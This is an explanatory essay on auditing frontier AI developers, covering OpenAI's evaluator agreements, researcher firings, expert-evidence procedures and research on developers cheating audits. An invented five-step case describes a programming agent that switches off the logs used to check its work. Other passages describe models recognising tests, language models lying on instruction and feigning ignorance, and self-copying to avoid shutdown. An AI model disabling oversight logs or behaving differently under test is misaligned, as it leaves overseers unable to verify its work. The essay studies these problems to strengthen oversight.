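OpenAI's 2026 agreements deal with these problems mostly by giving OpenAI more control. According to UA.News, Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can likewise talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Von Arx had the impression that only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees.

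If someone outside the approved group contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI also requires a record of formal conversations.

The rule on unapproved contacts is likely to discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from from speaking up, although a company has good reasons to know who is discussing its secrets with outsiders. An engineer who thinks their manager is hiding a problem can't raise it quietly with Apollo, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about the approach. OpenAI could make engineers less reluctant by having Apollo notify the board's Safety and Security Committee instead of management.

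*Staff attestation* is a developer's formal confirmation of something an evaluator learned from an employee. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in June. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records. If the records are missing and OpenAI won't attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that it therefore can't say whether monitoring was continuous, but it can't report what the engineer said.

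The right to report a refusal, like the right to comment on redactions, lets readers know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the wider right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the pilot. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because the engineer may have been wrong, OpenAI may have been unable to check the statement, or the statement may have been true and embarrassing. OpenAI could make refusals more informative by giving one of three reasons: the statement is false, the company can't verify it, or the company considers it confidential.

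An attestation isn't proof either, since the company is vouching for itself. Financial auditors have long had the same problem with letters in which a client's managers confirm facts about the accounts. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, auditors must obtain such letters but can't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. If managers refuse to confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities for the accounts and for giving the auditor information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. Apollo's terms allow it to mention a refusal but attach no such penalty.

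### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

On 8 October 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced these agreements, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang said publicly that the company had fired them the previous week. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and gave it only verbally, without saying what he had done or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

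Balesni said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

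Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports her saying that she had once needed the inbox for her work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the firings.

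Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. Both accounts could be partly true if managers tolerated someone's rule-breaking until that person became inconvenient.

The effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties (CNBC, 2026). An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to say little. OpenAI's list of approved employees may help, because anyone on it who speaks in a documented meeting can prove they had permission. But the documents also show OpenAI exactly who said what, so it would need to add a written promise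 not to punish honest answers.

### An argument in public

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about their agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI understood the entire assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

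These statements are compatible, because the largest run of reinforcement learning that OpenAI has ever done is still one part of one model's training. The two men disagree about whether that run is enough to judge Apollo's four claims. Nightingale's researchers sided with Apollo, predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. According to Infobae, neither side publicly identified any request that OpenAI had refused. If the two had been required to write a joint statement, they would have had to list the requests and answers, and readers could have seen how much they disagreed.

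### How courts handle opposing experts

Judges have a similar problem when each side hires its own expert. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and led some to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

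In England, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules gives experts a duty to help the court that overrides their duty to whoever pays them. A judge can order the opposing experts to hold a discussion. Lawyers and clients do not attend unless the court orders otherwise or all the parties and the experts agree. Afterwards the experts sign a statement of where they agree, where they disagree and briefly why, and any steps that could resolve the remaining disagreements.

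Several smaller rules make it easier for the experts to be frank. Nobody may refer at trial to what the experts said in the discussion unless the parties agree. The experts don't need their clients' permission to sign the statement, and what they agree on doesn't bind the clients. An expert who has significantly changed their opinion has to add a note explaining why.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note* (2016) describes much the same meeting, which it calls a conference of experts. The court can appoint a registrar or another suitable person to run it, and the experts then write a joint report on what they agree on, partly agree on and dispute. They may also give evidence together, which lawyers call a "hot tub". The judge takes the experts through the issues one at a time, and they can comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. English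 judges can also order experts to give evidence this way.

The evidence that hearing experts together works is mostly the opinions of participants. Hazel Genn's interim report on a pilot in Manchester (2012) found that judges liked the method and thought it saved time, but only a handful of cases had reached trial. A larger review for England's Civil Justice Council in 2016 also relied heavily on the views of judges and lawyers, which were mostly favourable. Satisfaction and shorter hearings are worth having, but they don't show that courts reached the right answer more often, which is very hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. Hearing experts together may also favour confident speakers over careful ones.

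AI audits differ from English expert meetings in two ways. First, a company engineer is an employee with no overriding duty to a court, and no judge can order either side to attend, hand over documents or explain a refusal. Second, both keep the discussion private, but their rules on disclosure are almost opposite. English courts let experts sign their conclusions without asking their clients, while OpenAI's terms require OpenAI's confirmation before Apollo can use what it learned in the discussion, unless Apollo finds separate proof. An AI company could adopt the English rule for technical conclusions without exposing any more of its secrets, because it would still have the right to redact them.

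### Adversarial collaboration in science

Scientists who disagree have no judge to settle the dispute. They usually publish a criticism, a reply and a reply to the reply, and end up no closer to agreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design a study together, with a neutral colleague as arbiter, and publish the result jointly.

Kahneman tried adversarial collaboration with Ralph Hertwig in a dispute about a reasoning error. People often judge a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would largely disappear if the question asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description, and Kahneman doubted it. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they ran experiments and published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate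 Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on the data but still interpreted them differently.

A later attempt went much better. Kahneman had found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of around $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, again with Mellers. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) reports that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 among the least happy fifth or so of people and kept rising among the rest. Neither man had to abandon his finding entirely, which probably helped, and they shared a dataset that could answer the question.

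The Forecasting Research Institute applied the idea to AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The participants spent about two months in 2023 exchanging arguments and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

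Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' own forecasts implied that the answer could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups did learn that much of their disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong. When the researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were roughly 40% and 30%.

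The sample was small, and people who volunteer for weeks of debate aren't typical. Still, the exercise suggests that discussion alone won't get an evaluator and a company to agree on whether a model is dangerous in general. They are more likely to agree on a narrow question, such as why a model failed one test, because they can run the test again.

### A failed safety test in five steps

The following procedure combines the court rules, adversarial collaboration and the AI exercises of the past two years. No court, company or standards body has published it, and the dispute in it is invented.

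A company says its programming agent almost never switches off the logs that let people check its work, and its safety policy allows this in at most 5% of runs. The company finds that the agent switched them off in 4 of 200 runs (2%), while an outside evaluator finds 24 of 200 (12%). The gap of 10 percentage points is four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Each side separately writes down its result, its protocol, and what it thinks the result means for the company's claim, then gives this to a third party before seeing the other side's findings. Neither side can then quietly soften its report, and the evaluator can't later claim to have already known about a weakness that the company pointed out.

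**Exchange of evidence.** The two sides swap transcripts, code and settings. The company notices that the logging software crashed in 9 of the evaluator's runs, and that the agent carried on without logs each time. It calls these faults in the test. Excluding those runs, the evaluator has 15 failures in 191 runs, or about 8%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 12%, a range that includes the 5% limit. The evaluator notices that the company's prompt contains the sentence "Company policy requires logs", which is absent from the product customers buy.

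Two engineers from the company and two evaluators meet for a day with a neutral chair, and without lawyers or executives. The engineer who wrote the company's test explains that early versions of the agent kept stopping to ask whether it needed the logs. This broke the automatic grading, so she added the sentence to stop the questions. She hadn't considered that it might also make the agent behave better. None of this is in the files, so under terms like Apollo's the evaluator would need an attestation before publishing it. By the end of the day, both sides accept that the crashes and the sentence are the only plausible explanations for the gap.

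To settle their disagreement, the company's engineers and the outside evaluator agree to re-run the test. They repair the logging software and choose 400 new tasks, which the agent will attempt once with the sentence and once without while both sides watch. Before the run, they write down their predictions. The company expects a failure rate below 5% even without the sentence, and the evaluator expects a rate above 5%. They also agree to treat the result as inconclusive if the 95% confidence interval includes 5%.

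The agent switches off the logs in 8 of 400 runs (2%) with the sentence and 36 of 400 (9%) without it. The interval for the 9% figure is about 6% to 12%, so the evaluator's prediction was right and the crashes had made little difference.

Both sides sign a joint statement of the two figures and the explanation for them, but they disagree about what follows. The company plans to add the sentence to its product and thinks the 2% is now the relevant number. The evaluator thinks the company should be judged on the 9%, because customers can edit the prompt and delete the sentence. They record both views in the statement, with reasons, and suggest resolving the disagreement by finding out how many customers change the prompt.

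The two sides started with incompatible numbers. In the statement, they still disagree about whether the company's claim covers customers who edit the prompt, but a regulator or buyer could form a view on that without reading any transcripts.

The re-run was more useful because the two sides had agreed on the rule beforehand. Otherwise, the company could have called the new tasks unrealistic after a 9% result, and the evaluator could have done the same after a 3% result.

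### Which steps AI audits have tried

AI evaluators have tried parts of this sequence, mostly in different exercises:

| Step | Closest example | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate written findings | OpenAI and Anthropic published separate reports in 2025 | They showed each other the results before publication, without depositing them first |
| Exchange of evidence | American, British and Singaporean teams shared code and transcripts in 2024 | No company was under examination |
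| Conference | Reviewers questioned OpenAI's researchers about gpt-oss in 2025 | A neutral chair and a joint record |
| Agreed decisive re-run | Singapore's team repeated its maths test with aligned settings in 2024 | Written predictions and a rule for deciding who was right |
| Joint statement with dissents | OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting some of the gpt-oss recommendations | The reviewers' signatures |

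The gpt-oss review came closest to a conference with a company. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss to the public, and it had trained a version of the model to be dangerous to see how much harm a criminal could do with it. Repeating that work would have taken more computing power and expertise than most outsiders have, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and evidence over several weeks. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers included METR and SecureBio, and they had a one-hour session to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

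The exchange changed the experiment, but OpenAI decided which recommendations to accept and wrote the public account of why it rejected the others. The same document had no space for reviewers to dispute those reasons, though including their responses would have added only a page or two.

Companies have more reason to avoid the agreed re-run than any other step, because it can publicly prove them wrong. A company might accept it more readily if it applied only to failures the company had already disputed in writing. By then the company would have told the public that the evaluator was wrong, so refusing to run the test again would look bad.

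## Results when the developer is assumed honest and when it is not

In the hypothetical dispute over missing logs, the re-run settled the matter only because the company supplied the agent it sells. If it had supplied a more careful one, both sides would have signed a statement that accurately described an agent the company doesn't sell. Test results alone can't rule this out, so every audit also depends on the audited party being honest about which system it submits.

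The *cooperative assumption* is that the developer answers truthfully and doesn't adapt its behaviour to the audit. The *adversarial assumption* is that it may select, alter or stage the evidence. An auditor who trusts a company's engineers can still ask what the same results would mean if they were cheating, because neither assumption is a judgement of anyone's character.

### Three hundred clean answers

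Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 harmful requests, and the model refuses every one. If the model complies with a share p of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model complies with less than about 1% of such requests.

The calculation assumes that the auditor's requests are treated like everyone else's. Suppose instead that the developer recognises a share q of them, perhaps because they come from the auditor's account, and makes sure the model answers those safely. The auditor then sees failures at rate p(1 − q), and the 1% bound applies to that rate. If q is 0.9, p could be as high as about 10%.

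A model with a true failure rate of 5% would have about a one in five million chance of passing this audit if the developer were honest. If a dishonest developer recognises 90% of the queries, the visible failure rate falls to 0.5%, and the chance of passing rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%.

| Share of queries the developer recognises | Upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean answers | Clean answers needed for a 1% bound |
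|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 90% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 99% | 30,000 |

More queries help as long as some go unrecognised, but the auditor doesn't know q, the share the developer recognises, and can't work it out from the clean answers. An honest auditor would therefore report the assumption along with the bound, which is 1% if the developer recognised none of the queries and 10% if it recognised nine in ten. The same arithmetic applies if the model recognises the test without the developer's help, but the remedies differ.

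### Repeating a test or bringing a new one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two ways for outsiders to check a safety claim. In a *confirmatory assessment*, the assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow from the results. In a *robustness assessment*, the assessor examines the same claim with different methods, which the assessor usually chooses.

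Assessors may re-run a test to confirm its result, usually when the result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. According to the Forum, re-running a test often reveals coding errors and unexpected sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Assessors may also review the method, for example by asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbes. Or they may review the whole argument that leads from the results to the decision to release the model.

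These are honest mistakes. If a developer ran ten tests and reported only the one its model passed, a re-run of that test would confirm the result. An assessor who brings a new test has a better chance of exposing the flattering choice, but still has to use whatever model the developer supplies:

| Problem | Re-running the developer's test | Bringing a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A coding error in the original test | Likely to find it | May find it, if the results conflict |
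| A test chosen because the model passes it | Won't find it | Likely to find it |
| A special, safer model supplied for the audit | Won't find it | Won't find it |

The Forum's robustness category includes "adversarial testing", which means trying to get around a model's safeguards as a criminal might. The adversary here is a malicious user, not the developer, whom the assessor may still trust completely.

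### What each level of assurance rules out

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are mostly a scale of how much deceit an audit could survive. Brundage and colleagues spell out what each level would catch and miss:

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions of a model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment |
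| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to model internals, samples of training logs and staff interviews | Carelessness, and selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
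| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. Even the third level wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical reader in a high-stakes case. The fourth is based partly on arms control verification, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

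Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level one $1 million or more, and the top two several million a year. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They based the levels on their own judgement and precedents from other industries, so the levels are more useful for deciding what an auditor should admit to not knowing than for estimating how often auditors would catch cheating.

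An honest company can also fail to reveal its risks. It may show auditors its well-behaved flagship product because that is easier to examine, while a riskier research model runs internally. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The higher levels require auditors to look at more of the company, which helps with both this problem and fraud.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

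Auditors rarely get all the resources they request, so they need to know which to prioritize. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how an audit improves with each of three resources: access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. A small neural network called a *probe* stood in for the auditor. It received whatever the auditor was allowed to see and gave a verdict, such as whether a response was a lie. The researchers knew the correct verdicts, so they could train the probe on some cases and score it on others.

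| Task | Models under audit | Access, from least to most | Queries | Size of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a manipulated response | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
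| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Reply, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the model's calculation. The size of the probe represents the auditor's computing power. Goyal and colleagues trained a probe 64 times for every combination of the three resources and drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a curve connects a point with deep access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

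**Fairness.** A *fairness gap* is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 2 to 10 points. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, except with the smaller probes. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the model.

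The benefit of computing power is probably exaggerated, because an auditor with 100 predictions can get a reasonable estimate by subtracting one group's average from the other's, which needs very little computing power. The probe first had to be trained on examples to do something similar.

**Manipulation.** In this task, the developer cheats by answering a query about one input with the model's response to another. It chooses the most similar input that gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence. For example, a lender asked about a rejected applicant might report the result for a nearly identical applicant whom it accepted.

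Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the probes' results, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. The layer closest to the input probably retains the most information about which input the model actually processed. Data beyond about 100 queries per model added little.

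These gains raise the average to only about 0.69, though that includes auditors with a single query per model. Auditors needed access to catch the cheat, but access didn't guarantee that they would.

The two tasks differ because they make different assumptions about whether the developer is honest. The fairness audit assumes that the responses are real. Extra queries make its estimate more precise, but if the responses aren't real, it is a precise estimate of the wrong thing. An auditor who accepts extra queries in place of access is therefore, in effect, agreeing to trust the developer.

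In the test on lies, the language models had judged whether statements were true or false after being told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. Mistral was the only one of the four models for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

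The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model pretending not to know the answer when a user has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned the quirks of lies told on instruction. An auditor who has practised on one kind of deception could therefore trust a method that barely works on another.

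Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This is sensible, and it makes phrases such as "reasonably necessary" in the Illinois law somewhat more specific. But their numbers won't transfer to a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and learned from synthetic data. The probes needed labelled examples of cheating, which a real auditor usually doesn't have. The contour charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look a little better than it would in normal use.

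The simulated developer also cheated in a simple way. When it substituted another input, it handed over the hidden layers from that input, so the probe could detect a mismatch. A determined developer could try to forge the hidden layers too. An auditor with the model's weights wouldn't need a probe, because they could run the query and compare the answers. The study does not test that level of access, but Goyal and colleagues suggest it as a next step.

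### Changing the model after a fairness audit

A developer can also give honest answers during the audit and then change the model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues treat this as a game in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). The auditor asks a limited number of questions, and the developer may then switch to any model that gives the same answers to them. The answers have to match because the auditor could ask again and notice a change.

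There is a proof that if the company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats picking them at random. An auditor normally uses one answer to decide what to ask next, but when a model is this flexible, its answer about one applicant places no limit on its answer about another, so earlier answers don't help the auditor choose later questions. Modern neural networks are close to this flexible, and experiments with common types of model confirmed that the more flexible ones are harder to audit.

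*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much the company can widen the fairness gap with the new model. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could flip to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses whom to check, the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, or zero if B is larger than N.

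For example, a bank with 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups, might approve 300 in the first group and 250 in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. To widen the gap, it could approve the 200 people it rejected in the first group and reject the 250 it approved in the second, so N is 450. If the auditor checks 200 of those 450 people, the bank can still change its decisions on the other 250, which would widen the gap by 250/500, from 10 points to 60. If the auditor instead picks 200 applicants at random, only about 90 will be among the 450, and the gap could reach about 82 points.

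A real bank wouldn't do this, because it would lose money by approving everyone in one group regardless of income. The formula describes a company that wants to be as unfair as possible and can use any model. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models on data about students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the gap widened by less than the formula allows. Still, the theory shows that a fairness certificate based on a few hundred known cases places no useful limit on unfairness in the other cases.

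Requiring a representative audit sample can help a dishonest developer. If the sample has to closely reproduce the model's overall fairness gap, the auditor can't use every query on the decisions the developer would gain most from flipping. Verma and colleagues state at one point that a stricter requirement reduces manipulation, but their detailed results for simple models show that it increases manipulation, which fits their explanation better.

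All of this assumes that the company knows which answers the auditor checked. The private retrieval method in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* hides the auditor's choices within a larger list. If the bank doesn't know which 200 of its 1,000 applicants the auditor checked and later changes ten decisions, there is only about an 11% chance that none of the ten is among the 200. Ten changes would move the gap by just 2 points. But the bank still knows the whole list, so it could treat only those 1,000 people fairly.

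Auditors are better protected against a dishonest developer when they have a second source of answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers a company that gives auditors a separate channel to its model. An auditor with only that channel cannot detect manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, so passing the audit shows only that the channel's answers meet it. But the auditor can compare those answers with other evidence, such as decisions that real customers received, even if that evidence is incomplete.

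The same check would help with the 300 harmful requests. If the true failure rate is 5%, another 300 requests from ordinary customer accounts should produce about 15 failures, while the auditor's account shows one or two. That difference would be hard to explain if the developer were honest. The check can't be run before a model has customers, which is when early warning would be most useful.

Auditors can also use what they already know about the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies when such knowledge exposes a cheating company and how to set the threshold for suspicion. Verma and colleagues summarise the lesson by saying that private knowledge can help, but a company that has the same knowledge can fit its answers to match.

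### Choosing one model out of many

A company can mislead an auditor without swapping or editing anything, by training many models that are about equally accurate and submitting the one that looks best on the audited measure. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this "soft manipulation" and uses "hard manipulation" for editing the model's parameters directly. An auditor with both the training data and the code would find hard manipulation, because the edit would appear in the code. The same access wouldn't reveal soft manipulation, because retraining the chosen model from that code and data produces the same model, and the rejected models don't appear anywhere.

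The second assurance level therefore has a gap. Auditors who reproduce a company's tests can discover that it reported only its best results for one model, but they won't necessarily discover that it trained 20 others. For that, they need a full account of the company's training runs, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for the third level.

The best-documented case of selective submission is Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons between 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4, along with another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten variants.

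The ranking method assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength, but the highest of several scores is biased upward. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

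Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the uncertainty ranges of the identical models overlap. They do, and chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the objection, which was that a company could publish the higher score, not that the identical models differed in quality.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena points out that the figure depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

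The highest score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors too high. Arena's figure of an 11-point gain therefore implies a standard error of about 5. The ranges in the researchers' own experiment imply a standard error of about 11, which would give a gain of about 24 points. Most of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about how many votes a company waits for before choosing a variant. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models, and Arena is defending its product.

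New votes correct a score that was high by luck. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets companies test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's public release. If a company releases a model first on Arena, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Singh and colleagues had wanted stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time.

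In a joint audit, the equivalent of new votes is a fresh set of test items for the model the company picks. Fresh items won't help if that model is better on the audited measure but worse on something nobody measured. Choosing the best of several models is ordinary engineering, and a company that does it may be honest. The auditor mainly needs to know how many models the company chose from, so *Adversarial Multiplicity* is right to warn about disclosure that starts with the chosen model.

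### Betting against the model

Auditors often test only 10 to 50 cases, looking at each result before deciding what to try next and when to stop. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. An auditor who keeps checking for a significant result will eventually find one by chance, even if the model is fine, and the developer could then fairly dismiss the finding.

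Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that allows this freedom. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs, making up at least a certain share of the total, on which the model's average score falls below a target. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. If the evidence rejects it, the model has failed.
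- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of tests and stay on it. If the evidence rejects this, the model has passed this particular audit.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model is at least 80% accurate. To test it, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each answer before seeing it. If the auditor suspects that the model gets only 50% of chemistry questions right, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the model is 80% accurate, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. If the model is more accurate, the auditor should expect to lose.

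The auditor declares a failure when the stake reaches 20. For example, five wrong answers and three right ones bring it to about 24. If the model has no failure mode, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, regardless of how the auditor chooses the questions or when they stop, which is what "anytime-valid" means. An auditor can also adjust the odds during the test or spread the stake over several possible starting points, in case it takes a while to find the failure mode.

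The auditor's null is harder to test because the auditor might still find something until the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then. After that, the auditor bets the other way, on the model doing well.

Rejecting the auditor's null does not show that the model is sound unless the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any failure mode that exists. The experiments used a set of hard science questions and a simulated model that was worse at chemistry. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand often missed the problem and passed the model. Auditors who adapted did much better, and one who knew where the fault was could prove it with about 15 to 25 questions.

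Another test applied the method to a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

Two parties to a joint audit could use this method to agree on a stopping rule in advance while leaving the auditor free to follow up surprises, so neither could complain that the other had stopped at a convenient moment. The guarantee protects the developer against a lucky auditor but not the auditor against a dishonest developer, because it depends on the model answering test questions as it would answer anyone's. If a model gets half of its chemistry questions wrong but the developer recognises and fixes 90% of the auditor's, the auditor sees an error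 rate of 5%, well below the 20% allowed. The auditor then loses the bets, and the model passes with a valid statistical guarantee.

### Access in exchange for cooperation

There is a good argument for treating the developer as a partner even if the auditor has doubts. Outsiders with only a customer account can't rule out most kinds of cheating, and in Goyal and colleagues' experiment they couldn't detect it at all from yes-or-no predictions. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model, while a team with only API access didn't. A company is more likely to give auditors the access they need if it trusts them. On this view, an auditor who begins with suspicion will learn less, which would benefit a company that is cheating.

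The objection is that a company can withdraw its cooperation when the findings become damaging. Suppose 100 companies admit auditors, 30 of them have a serious fault, and 20 of those 30 end the audit before the report comes out. The public then sees 80 reports, ten of which describe a serious fault. Even if every report is accurate, one company in eight appears to have a serious fault, when the real figure is three in ten.

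A company can also withdraw in less dramatic ways, such as answering requests slowly or limiting the audit from the start. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had set these limits before anyone knew what the investigation would find.

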